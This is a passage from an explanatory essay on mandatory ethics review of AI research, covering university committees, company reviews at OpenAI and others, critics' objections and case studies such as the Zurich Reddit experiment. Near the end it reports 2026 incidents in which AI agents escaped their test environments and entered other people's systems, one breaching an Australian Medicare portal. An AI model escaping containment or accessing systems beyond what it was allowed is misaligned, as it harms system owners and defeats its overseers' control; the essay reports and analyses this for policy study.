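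If an OpenAI team trained a model to read workers' stress from video, the model might pass every test for hacking, biological weapons and disobedience. Those tests would not cover an employer using the model as intended, to find out which staff were struggling. The company could consider such uses under its other policies, but the rule on moving between stages does not require it to.

OpenAI may be moving towards earlier safety reviews. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration, and its initial guidelines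 cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of models that misbehave. Even a full safety case would leave out most of what the ESR covers, such as unfairness to particular groups or the effect of a technology on jobs.

### Can a company judge itself?

Companies profit from the research their committees review, and they employ most of the reviewers. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, warns that commercial interests can conflict with researchers' duties to participants, and that large companies have far more money and legal help than participants do. The conflict is probably worse when research could harm society, because people outside the study have not consented and may not know the research exists.

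Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A university, by contrast, cannot approve research that its IRB has refused.

Still, companies have sometimes turned down business or stopped work because of their own reviews. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on the advice of its internal AI ethics committee, Aether. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had refused to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, after an internal review concluded that the system might repeat past discrimination by race and gender. Both decisions were about work for customers, and the public has to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts of them.

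OpenAI has also interrupted its own research. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest models. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them reached the internet. These pauses show that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule. However, OpenAI was responding to models that had already broken out, and advance review had not prevented this.

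The police equipment maker Axon has had both success and failure with the ethics board of outside experts it set up in 2018. Axon could ignore the board's votes, but its members were free to object in public. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Axon paused the project after a public outcry, and nine board members resigned.

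Companies can also use internal review to protect themselves from criticism by their own researchers. In 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She left in the dispute that followed; she said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters reported that year that the company had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that managers had asked some authors not to present Google's technology negatively. An academic conference published Gebru's paper in 2021.

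Employees who raise ethical problems also depend on the company for their jobs. In a round of layoffs in March 2023, Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules.

One possible answer is to let outsiders examine a company's work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine parts of its safety work from inside the company. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

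Several AI safety researchers thought this fell well short of what OpenAI had promised. In September, chief executive Sam Altman had said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argued that these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

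OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

Outside assessors can be useful even with limited access. NPR credits them with raising public awareness of the risks, and mentions a recent METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. But the four organisations at OpenAI are assessing the safety of models and of the company's controls, and nobody has asked them to judge whether a research project is fair to the people it may eventually affect.

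## The case against mandatory review

Most of the arguments against mandatory review come from academics who have had to go through it. Historians, anthropologists, doctors and lawyers have criticised ethics committees since the 1960s, mainly over research on people. AI researchers joined them after NeurIPS began asking for broader impact statements in 2020. Most opponents think review interferes with too much research, but some think it approves too much.

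### Academic freedom

Academic freedom means that scholars can choose what to study, and publish what they find, without permission from people in power. In *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), a report for the American Association of University Professors, a group led by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that IRBs already threaten this freedom. IRB members judge for themselves how risky a colleague's project is and how much its results would matter, and can forbid it if they think the results don't justify the risk. The regulations provide no appeal. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a vocal group of data scientists has opposed ethics statements in AI by appealing to academic freedom and the ideal that science should be neutral about values.

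The threat would grow if reviewers also weighed effects on society. Reviewers can usually agree that a drug might injure a volunteer, but they may disagree about whether software that spots migrants crossing a desert does good or harm, because the answer depends on their views on immigration. Opponents expect such a panel to end up voting on policy. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Inside Higher Ed that ideologically controversial social science already tempts IRBs to favour their own preferences.

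Reviewers may also have something to lose from the findings. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* gives the example of a Massachusetts health department committee that reviews studies using the state's cancer registry. Such a study might show that the department itself needed to act.

In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the Common Rule's narrow scope on democratic grounds. He argued that people whom research puts at risk should have some say in the rules, but that a university committee does not represent them and cannot coordinate its decisions with other committees. He thought only representative institutions could legitimately decide what research is permissible and how to share its benefits and harms.

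In *International scope of biomedical research ethics review*, Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) asked experts in 22 countries whether their rules let committees consider the effects of biomedical research on society. Eight countries, including Canada, China and the United Kingdom, require committees to do so. Thirteen permit it, though in ten of those the rules just don't forbid it. Only the United States prohibits it. Ethics review can evidently work without this prohibition, but the experts described rules rather than decisions, so their answers cannot show whether committees abroad stay out of politics.

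The bar may not stop American committees from making political judgements either. According to *Dealing With the Long-Term Social Implications of Research* (2011), IRBs often consider social implications even though the regulations strongly discourage it. If so, they are probably leaving some political judgements unrecorded.

Supporters of review find the objection harder to answer when the possible harm comes from a finding rather than a tool. *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, published by PRIM&R, an American association for research ethics professionals, asks what would happen if researchers had to anticipate the social effects of their work. It mentions the gunman who appealed to genetics research to justify murdering ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022. A panel that refused such research because racists might cite it would be doing what the AAUP fears. Asking the geneticists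 to explain clearly what their results do not imply would interfere with them much less.

The argument from academic freedom is strong against a university panel that can veto whatever it considers bad for society. It is much weaker against a panel that can only ask for safeguards, or one that can refuse a project only for harms listed in law and must give written reasons and allow appeals.

### Foresight

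Nobody can reliably predict how people will use a basic method. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. An ethics panel might have asked about translators' jobs, but it would hardly have predicted ChatGPT, which is built on the same design.

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a similar complaint in The Spectator Australia (2020) after attending NeurIPS, writing that even a paper on how to speed up an algorithm now needed a section on the good and evil it might do. He also called algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias", which is hard to reconcile with the American health algorithm that selected too few Black patients for extra care. But his complaint about obscure techniques does not depend on that claim.

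If reviewers cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one, they may reward whoever writes best. In *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, the historian Zachary Schrag (2011) recounts that the sociologist Laura Stark observed something similar at three university ethics committees, all of which considered spelling and typing errors when judging proposals.

AI has also made it easy to produce fluent predictions. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to assess the ethics of social science proposals. In about a minute, it returns a structured report with a risk score and suggested improvements. Grohmann built it to help researchers design better studies and prepare for committee review, but an applicant could use a similar tool to produce a plausible list of risks without thinking about any of them.

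Supporters reply that many projects have fairly obvious uses, such as police use of software that recognises people by their walk. NeurIPS authors seemed to recognise that theory papers have less obvious uses, since those who wrote them opted out of the impact statement far more often than those who wrote applied papers. Stanford's panel also found new risks in most of the seed proposals it read, so the researchers could have foreseen more than they did. However, nobody has checked how many of those risks became real.

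The argument succeeds for basic methods. Compulsory review of a faster algorithm would probably waste everyone's time, and a sensible scheme would exempt such work. But surveillance research can also look like basic research. Computer vision researchers regularly publish general methods for "person re-identification", which means recognising the same person in footage from different cameras. An exemption for general methods could exempt these papers too.

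### Suppression of useful work

Some of the most useful AI research looks alarming in a summary. To find out whether a model can help someone make a poison or write effective propaganda, researchers have to try to make it do so. Studies of bias can also look alarming. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software on photographs of 1,270 politicians, sorted by sex and skin type. A nervous reviewer might have thought they were building a racial database. The study found that the software misjudged the sex of up to 35% of the darker-skinned women but less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

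Schneider points out that an IRB suffers little if it refuses a good project, because researchers dare not antagonise it. But if it approves a project that causes trouble, the university may face embarrassment, lawsuits and federal sanctions.

The best-documented examples concern research on people. The anthropologist Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to learn what causes terrorism. Schrag reports that an ethics committee blocked the work because it believed prisoners could not consent freely, and because the interviews might lead to the arrest of other terrorists. The committee's chair was an expert on how car window coatings and tints affect drivers. In another case, researchers could not buy single cigarettes to find out which shops were selling them illegally.

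*Environmental health and justice and the right to research* describes an IRB's refusal to approve a study of toxic chemicals in breast milk. Two funders had already assessed and supported the project. The IRB doubted the study's scientific value, although the study addressed a question that mattered to the Native communities concerned.

A committee can also discourage a project without refusing it. According to *How Institutional Review Boards can be (and are) Weaponized Against Academic Freedom*, an article in the newsletter Unsafe Science, some IRBs delay politically sensitive studies, hoping the researchers will give up. Graduate students are especially likely to choose a safer topic because they have limited time. Deliberate delay is hard to prove, but a slow review could have the same effect whatever the committee's motive.

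One reply is that reviewers can be told to weigh the downsides of refusing. Germany's committees, for example, ask what society would lose if nobody did the research. The AI schemes have also been lenient so far. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in its first year, and NeurIPS has rejected very few papers on ethical grounds. But nobody has counted the researchers who didn't apply because they expected trouble.

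Another reply is that researchers can describe almost any dangerous project as a warning. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford published a study of software that they said could often tell from a photograph whether someone was gay. They said they were exposing a threat to gay people's privacy. Critics answered that the software might be picking up glasses, make-up and camera angles, and that the paper could encourage governments to try the idea. Someone outside the team needed to ask whether the warning was worth the risk.

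Mandatory review could suppress tests of dangerous abilities, which is a good reason to have people who understand these tests review them quickly. It doesn't justify exempting the tests altogether, because they are also the research in which a careless team could do the most damage.

### Growth of bureaucracy

Ethics committees originally dealt with dangerous medical experiments, but they now also oversee interviews, surveys and observation. In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), a history of this expansion, Schrag argues that officials applied rules designed for medicine without ever showing that social scientists were systematically abusing people.

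Some ethics committees have made absurd demands for written consent. When the researcher Irena Grugulis wanted to study how people learned skills at a computer games company, her committee at first demanded it from about 250 workers, every delivery person and any barista who served them coffee. The AAUP describes a linguist whose IRB wanted members of a preliterate tribe to read and sign a consent form. Morshed Mannan, who directs research ethics at Edinburgh Law School, explains in *From Inside Ethics Review Boards*, written with Tapscott (2026), that a signed form may even put a Rohingya refugee at risk.

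Committees also disagree with one another. Schrag cites a study in which 18 committee chairs received an identical proposal and gave dramatically different responses.

Schneider's *The Censor's Hand* (2015) argues that such problems are built into the system. According to Schneider, IRBs answer to almost nobody, have vague principles where they need clear rules, and cover more specialties than their members can understand. He concludes that bad decisions will continue however well-meaning the members are.

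Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, came to a similar view after two years on Stanford's IRB. According to a review of his book *From Oversight to Overkill* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he believed he was doing good work there but began to have doubts after moving to Baylor College of Medicine in 1999 and hearing scientists' stories. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs*, another review, notes that the small federal office supervising IRBs can threaten a whole institution by withdrawing an IRB's permission to operate. The 2001 suspension of research at Johns Hopkins showed universities how serious that could be and gave them a strong reason to be too careful.

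According to the AAUP's *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, about 75% of the largest American research institutions had extended IRB review to all their research on human subjects, including work the government did not require them to review.

The 2017 revision of the Common Rule freed oral history from review, but Schrag said in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017) that the changes did not go far enough. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, call the present period one of "hyper-protectionism". In 2006 Evan Morris, who studies brain imaging, asked an IRB for permission to be a subject in his own experiment so that his students could watch. The IRB's questions included "How will the investigator consent himself?", and its approval arrived after the semester had ended.

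Defenders of IRBs accept some of this. The bioethicist George Annas, in *Research Censorship on Campus*, described Schneider's case as "over-the-top and compelling". A reviewer in Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* conceded that the procedures can produce absurdities, but said the system exists because researchers have behaved abominably when nobody was watching them. The critics also rely largely on stories about committees at their worst, which cannot show how the average project fares.

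Schrag's claim that social science has a clean record applies poorly to AI, where biased health software and faulty face matches have already hurt people. Opponents can reply that products caused this harm, so governments should regulate products. But teams choose the training data and the measure of success during research, which is where the health algorithm went wrong.

The history of IRBs is a strong argument against simply handing AI research to them, and even some of the people behind Stanford's ESR agree. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) oppose expanding an already overburdened system and favour coaching researchers through a separate process. They admit that this process might become a perfunctory "ethics checklist" if it had to handle hundreds or thousands of proposals. The ESR requires only a page, but IRBs also expanded in ways nobody planned, even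 interfering with the ordering of coffee. A new scheme would need a narrow scope and firm deadlines to avoid growing in the same way.

### Displacement

If one university or country makes review burdensome, researchers may take their projects elsewhere. *Beyond Research Ethics* uses the term "jurisdiction hopping" for moving research to avoid particular rules. AI researchers can move more easily than most scientists because they can often work with a laptop and rented computing power, and many could get a job at a company.

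Mandatory review could make matters worse by pushing research from universities into companies. University teams usually publish their methods, and outsiders can criticise them. If the same people did the work inside a company, the public might learn nothing about it until the product appeared. A company may also be able to avoid review without moving a project, by calling the work product development instead of research.

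There is very little evidence of how often researchers leave because of ethics review. Those who do don't usually announce it, and pay and access to computers would tempt many of them anyway. The survey at Stanford suggests that a light review does not drive many people away, because every researcher who replied was willing to go through it again. A heavier review might have a different effect.

Supporters also point out that a rule can be worth having even if some people avoid it. Funders could agree on common requirements, and a national law could cover companies as well as universities, though neither would stop a team from moving abroad. The risk of driving research elsewhere is a serious objection to strict rules that apply only to universities, but a weaker one to a short review or a law that covers everyone in a country.

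### Ethics washing

Some critics object that review is too weak. They fear "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses an ethics procedure to make a harmful project look respectable. The sociologist Gresham Sykes raised this worry in the 1960s, before the term existed, when he warned that a review committee might become a rubber stamp, "giving the appearance of a solution, rather than the substance" (quoted in Schrag).

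Researchers can use ethics approval to defend a study against criticism, as a case at the University of Zurich shows. In 2024 and 2025, researchers there secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to see whether they changed people's minds. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. When the researchers eventually told the moderators, the researchers pointed out that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university later said the committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but that this advice was not binding. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

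Review can also weaken researchers' own sense of responsibility, and a team that has passed may stop asking ethical questions about its work. Waeiss and colleagues worry that the focus on IRBs encourages investigators to leave the ethics of their work to the institution.

The deeper objection is that most reviewers ask how to do a project more safely, and seldom whether anyone should do it. Stanford's panel let the workplace stress sensor go ahead after the team promised to describe the sensor's privacy features in every paper. Someone who believes employers should never measure their workers' stress would see that approval as a failure. The EU's AI Act is stricter about such products. Since February 2025 it has banned most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

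Supporters can answer that abolishing review would not produce such bans. The stress sensor would have gone ahead without even the promise. A review can also uncover problems that later lead lawmakers to ban a practice. But this defence holds only if outsiders can see what the reviewers found, and most committees publish very little. The charge of ethics washing is therefore convincing against any scheme that cannot refuse a project and keeps its decisions secret. Publishing refusals, conditions and disagreements would answer much of the objection, though not for people who want certain research banned outright.

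### Milder alternatives

Many opponents of mandatory review favour training, and few think researchers should do as they like. Schrag wants each discipline to teach the ethical problems its own researchers are likely to meet, instead of using courses written for doctors. *The Ethics Police?*, a study of how IRB members see their own power, also recommends more education, partly to reduce tension between committees and researchers.

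Training can reach people whom no committee ever sees, and it stays useful when a project changes. But it cannot stop someone who understands the risk and goes ahead anyway. Leaving training to institutions can also produce large gaps. Grohmann reports that Austria has no legal requirement for ethics review in social science, and that training and access to committees vary widely. Some researchers who want a review cannot get one, which makes it harder for them to publish or join international projects.

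Under voluntary consultation, researchers would ask for advice when they thought they needed it, and might speak more openly to an adviser who could not block their work. But the people most in need of advice may not ask for it. Germany's largely voluntary committees hear very few cases, and some of the Stanford researchers would return to the ESR only if they had to.

The AAUP would exempt research on adults that consists entirely of surveys, interviews or observing behaviour in public places, which would remove many of the silliest cases from review. Applied to AI, the same principle could exempt a stress detector trained on public videos, even though building a tool to monitor people may be harmful in a way that watching them in public is not. Schrag suggests that an outside reader could check some studies before publication for passages that might harm an identifiable person, which would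 suit an anthropologist's book better than a model whose code is already online.

Schneider would rely on punishment after the event. He notes that doctors and journalists can do great harm, yet no board approves each treatment or interview question in advance. Courts and professional bodies punish those who do wrong, and could do the same with researchers. This would spare everyone else the paperwork and give researchers a reason to be careful about harms that no committee had thought of.

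Liability works best when victims know who hurt them. A man wrongly arrested because of a software error can sue the police, but he would probably struggle to win a case against the academics who published the underlying method years earlier. A university team could never pay for a disaster that affected millions of people. The comparison with doctors is also incomplete, because doctors need a licence to practise and regulators must approve new drugs before they go on sale.

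The last alternative is to regulate products instead of research. Regulators can test a finished product for a particular use, so they have less need to guess, and scientists remain free to explore. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work shows that product rules can be stricter than any ethics panel has been. But a criminal who downloads a published model does not need a product licence, and a government may exempt its own police or spies. Product rules would also have done little about the OpenAI research model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026, before the company released it.

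## Does review prevent harm?

Nobody has measured how much harm mandatory review prevents. The best evidence that it works would be a finding that reviewed projects do less harm than similar unreviewed ones. Changes made to a project's design after review are weaker evidence, since a change may not protect anyone. Agreement between panels is weaker still, because both may be wrong. When panels disagree about whether to approve a proposal, the decision depends partly on who read it.

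Researchers have often tested whether reviewers agree with each other, and have occasionally tested whether review changes a project's design. For AI, the evidence on design changes comes mainly from two sources. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the ESR had influenced their project. Among papers flagged at ICLR, 17% of resubmissions showed changes in methods or procedures. Ethics committees for research on people have a much longer record.

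### Research on ethics committees

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, published by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady in 2011, covers 43 empirical studies of American IRBs. The IRBs differed in how they applied the same federal rules, how long they took and what they decided, but there was little evidence on whether they protected research participants.

A broader 2015 review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, covered 198 papers. About three quarters assessed administrative processes, and half reported the views of committee members. Only seven studied research participants, whom the committees are meant to protect.

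*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews, but in half they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, the panels did not address ways of reducing it in 21% of reviews. Members may have considered some of these points before the meeting, but the figures suggest that IRBs request changes to consent forms much more reliably than they examine risks.

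### The same proposal before several committees

The clearest test of agreement is to send one proposal to several committees that don't know they are being compared. Gale, Hyde and Modi did this with 12 British committees in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016). The proposal was for a real trial on whether to stop feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. Stopping and continuing were both already common practice. Babies would be enrolled unless their parents opted out.

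Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it because of the opt-out, which one of them called "recruitment without consent". Ten of the 12 objected to a sentence in the leaflet for parents suggesting that babies outside the trial might face more risk. Three of the ten thought it might pressure parents into taking part, one called it disingenuous, and the other six asked for it to be removed or replaced. The researchers replaced it with a milder sentence. Review therefore improved the leaflet, but the committees disagreed about whether the trial should happen at all.

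A single proposal may be unusually divisive, so a comparison in the English Midlands in 2004 and 2005 used 18 real applications. Three committees reviewed each one independently. They all reached the same decision on 11 applications and disagreed on seven. Some agreement would occur by chance, and the usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

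Kappa is 0 when committees agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.29 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.73). The committees probably agreed more often than they would by chance, but with only 18 applications it is hard to be sure.

A recent Australian test is closer to the problems of AI research, because it concerned the reuse of old data. Warren, McWhirter and Eckstein (2025), in *Ethics Review Body Benchmarking Activity*, invited 188 committees to review a mock request for data from an earlier trial on premature babies. Eighteen returned records of their discussions. Six reviewed a version in which the parents had originally agreed to future research. Two approved it, two rejected it and two wanted revisions or more information. The other 12 reviewed a version in which the original consent form did not mention future research. Ten asked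 for changes or more information, and two rejected it.

The committees also raised different concerns. Warren and colleagues identified 47 themes in the records, but only 11 appeared in at least half of the records. Of the comments on whether the data was de-identified, 35% accepted the researchers' claim that it was and 35% disputed it. The committee whose concerns were least like the others' was highly confident that its decision would match theirs.

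The Australian committees knew the application was mock and may have treated it differently from a real one. They were also the few that volunteered. Still, the legal status of much AI research depends on whether data is identifiable, and experienced reviewers disagreed about this when given the same application.

### Is consistency the right measure?

In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe accept that ethics review is too complex to reduce to an algorithm, but argue that this does not excuse inconsistent demands or decisions. Their article is about a scheme in England in which several committees discuss the same project and the organisers compare the minutes. The Australian test used the same approach.

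Others think consistency is a poor measure of quality. At a webinar held by the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversee American IRBs, the bioethicist Holly Taylor said the goal was not for every IRB to reach the same conclusion (*On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, 2024). The sociologist Laura Stark explained that a board often follows its own earlier decisions. Two boards can therefore disagree even if each treats researchers fairly by its own precedents.

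This explains some of the disagreement, but a researcher whose board happens to have a strict precedent still loses the project. AEREO, a research consortium that studies whether IRBs work, is trying to develop a system of precedent that different boards could use.

Speakers at the webinar discussed four other ways to judge an IRB:

- checking whether approved studies follow the rules
- accreditation and inspection by people from other IRBs
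- asking research participants about their experiences
- examining the quality of the board's discussions

Luke Gelinas, who chairs an IRB at the commercial review company Advarra, would judge a board's decision by whether it was justified by what the board knew at the time. He explained that participants' experiences, though they seem the most direct measure, can mislead. Someone may be hurt through bad luck or a researcher's mistake even if the board was careful, and a careless board may approve a dangerous study in which nobody happens to be hurt.

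The webinar followed a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that OHRP and the Food and Drug Administration oversee about 2,300 IRBs but had never assessed how well reviews protect people. OHRP aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year. GAO asked the government to convene experts to examine possible measures of IRB effectiveness and to adopt them as appropriate. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although the government adopted no new measure. In December 2025 OHRP was still working on better ways to choose which IRBs to inspect, and said staff cuts were slowing the work.

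The position is much the same outside government. *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies*, published in March 2025, says there are still no established measures of how well ethics committees work. Managers may not be looking for such measures. In interviews described in Relias Media's *Participant Protection Is IRBs' Mission but Difficult to Measure*, IRB directors were asked what makes a good IRB. They mentioned matters such as compliance and staff qualifications, but not the protection of participants.

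### Why there is no comparison with unreviewed research

Doctors test a drug by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who don't. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that testing IRBs this way would be impossible or very difficult, because it would expose people to the risks of unreviewed research. It would also break the rules at most American universities.

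Even a study that escaped review would not show what research would be like without IRBs. Researchers learn what committees accept and design their projects accordingly, so few submit obviously unethical ones. Rosenfeld points out that a study that removed one board's decisions but left the rest of the system in place would probably greatly underestimate the system's effect. Research after 1974 may be safer than research at the time of Tuskegee, but the effect of review is hard to isolate because the law, the press and researchers' own attitudes all changed in the same years.

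Lynch, Nicholls and colleagues (2019), in *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection*, see several reasons to believe that IRBs protect people but insist on testing that belief against outcomes as well as procedures. The title refers to a well-known joke among doctors that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The benefit of ethics review is less obvious than that of a parachute, because nobody can see what would have happened to a project without it.

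Unlike medicine, AI has a large amount of unreviewed research alongside the reviewed kind. In McKee's count of AI papers with human data, only about a quarter reported an independent review and fewer than a fifth reported participants' consent. Someone could follow reviewed and unreviewed projects and count complaints, retractions and harmful uses, but the result would be hard to interpret. Teams that seek review may already be more careful, which would make review look more effective than it is, or they may do riskier work, which would make it look less effective.

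Without such a comparison, people on both sides argue from well-known failures. These cases can reveal gaps in a system, but not how often review succeeds, because projects that reviewers improved get little publicity.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people in its "emotional contagion" experiment. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. The public outcry came in 2014, when the journal PNAS published the results and users learned that Facebook had tried to alter their emotions without asking them.

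Facebook's internal review was the only one before the experiment. Facebook was not subject to the Common Rule, and Cornell University did not review its researcher's part in the work. More than two years after the experiment ended, the journal added an editorial expression of concern, which Prunkl and colleagues attribute to pressure from the research community.

No independent reviewer had asked whether the sample included children or people with depression, or whether Facebook could tell users about the experiment afterwards. An IRB would normally ask these questions, but it might well have approved the experiment anyway. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that a board could reasonably have approved it without full consent because the risk was small. Review would then have led to a better-run study, perhaps with an explanation to users at the end.

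Review failed because Facebook's research was outside the reviewers' jurisdiction. A funding condition would not have applied, since Facebook needed no grant, and a journal can act only after the research is done. Of the models proposed for AI, only a law that covers privately funded research would have required an outside review before the work began. Later in 2014, Facebook set up a new review panel of its own staff.

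### The University of Minnesota and Linux

Linux is the operating system on most web servers and, in modified form, on Android phones. Anyone may propose a change to its code, and experienced programmers called maintainers check each one. In 2020 two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether a malicious contributor could get past the maintainers. They submitted a few small changes under false names that looked like repairs but would have made Linux less secure. They said they warned the maintainers before any flawed change could be adopted, and a later investigation by Linux developers found that none had been adopted.

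The researchers did not consult the university's IRB beforehand, because they did not think they were studying people. They consulted the IRB after others had criticised the project, and it decided that the work was not human research. A leading security conference accepted the paper.

In April 2021 Linux maintainers received more poor-quality changes from the same research group. The researchers said these had nothing to do with the experiment, but a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, no longer trusted them and banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then rechecked 435 past contributions from the university and found that most were sound but 39 needed repair. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper.

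The IRB's finding is hard to defend. The researchers wrote to living people, deceived them and studied how they responded, which looks very much like "interaction" as the Common Rule uses the term. The finding makes sense only if the study examined a procedure for checking code, not the people who carried it out. University IRBs often make the same distinction when they decide that a study of an algorithm is not about people.

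A correct finding in advance would have protected the maintainers. An IRB could have required the team to get permission from a senior member of the Linux project, as security testers do when a company hires them to test its defences. The IRB would have had less reason to consider everyone who relies on Linux, because its job is to protect research subjects. The ESR would have covered those people, and a short statement of risks to society might have made the danger obvious. Germany's committees could have covered them too, but only if the researchers had recognised a problem and asked for advice, which they had not done with their own IRB.

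### The University of Zurich and Reddit

Before the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on Reddit, a committee reviewed the project and saw several of the problems. In April 2024 it told the researchers that the study was exceptionally challenging and that they should justify their approach better. It also advised them on informing participants and obeying the forum's rules.

The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The team posted more than 1,700 over about four months without disclosing them. For some comments, it used AI to guess the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, and tailored the argument to those traits. According to the forum's moderators, the committee had approved arguments based on general values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

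The committee could do little about this because its opinion was only advisory. Swiss law gives ethics committees binding powers over health research, but this study was social science. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first.

An American IRB with the same concerns could have refused approval until the plan addressed them, and the team would have needed its permission before changing the design. China's rules also prohibit going beyond an approved plan. Stanford's panel has less power, but the researchers would have had to answer its questions before they received their grant. They could also have used a safer design. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum by showing the replies to paid evaluators instead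 of posting them.

The committee would have needed follow-up as well as power, because a committee that never looks at a plan again after approving it will not discover that the team has changed it. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them after it was over.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and entered other people's computer systems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not learn of this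 until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

As far as is publicly known, nobody outside the companies reviewed the tests in advance. The people who decided the precautions were good enough worked for the organisation that wanted the results. The owners of the systems that the agents entered did not know about the tests, so they could not object. Whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests is still disputed.

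Most of the proposed forms of review would have missed the problem. The companies had not set out to study people, so an IRB would have had no reason to review the work. They did not need a grant, so a funder's review would not have applied. Conference reviewers would have seen the work only if the companies had tried to publish it, and a review before release would have come too late.

The closest match is the biosafety committee, which sets a laboratory's containment measures before an experiment begins and includes members who represent the surrounding community. A similar committee for AI could ask what an agent could reach if its barriers failed, who would be monitoring it and how quickly they could stop it. Chinese applicants already have to explain how they will monitor a system and respond to an emergency. But the companies' own engineers presumably believed their barriers would hold,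 and a panel of ethicists and lawyers would probably not have found a technical flaw that specialists had missed. The committee would need members who know how to break out of such systems.

A duty to report would have helped even if review had failed. A rule like the 24-hour reporting limit in the US policy on dangerous biology, combined with a duty to warn the owners of any affected system, could have saved the Australian government about three months.

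### A study that could settle the question

The most convincing test would assign proposals to review at random. It would be wrong to withhold IRB review from a drug trial to measure the resulting harm, but review of societal harm is new, and most AI projects do without it anyway. A funder could keep every existing safeguard and randomise only the additional review. An independent officer would read all the proposals and exclude from randomisation any that looked too dangerous to go without that review.

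The funder would divide applicants into three groups:

- Applicants in the comparison group follow the usual procedure.
- Applicants in the statement group also write about the project's risks to society, but no panel responds.
- Applicants in the review group write the same statement and must satisfy a panel before they get the money.

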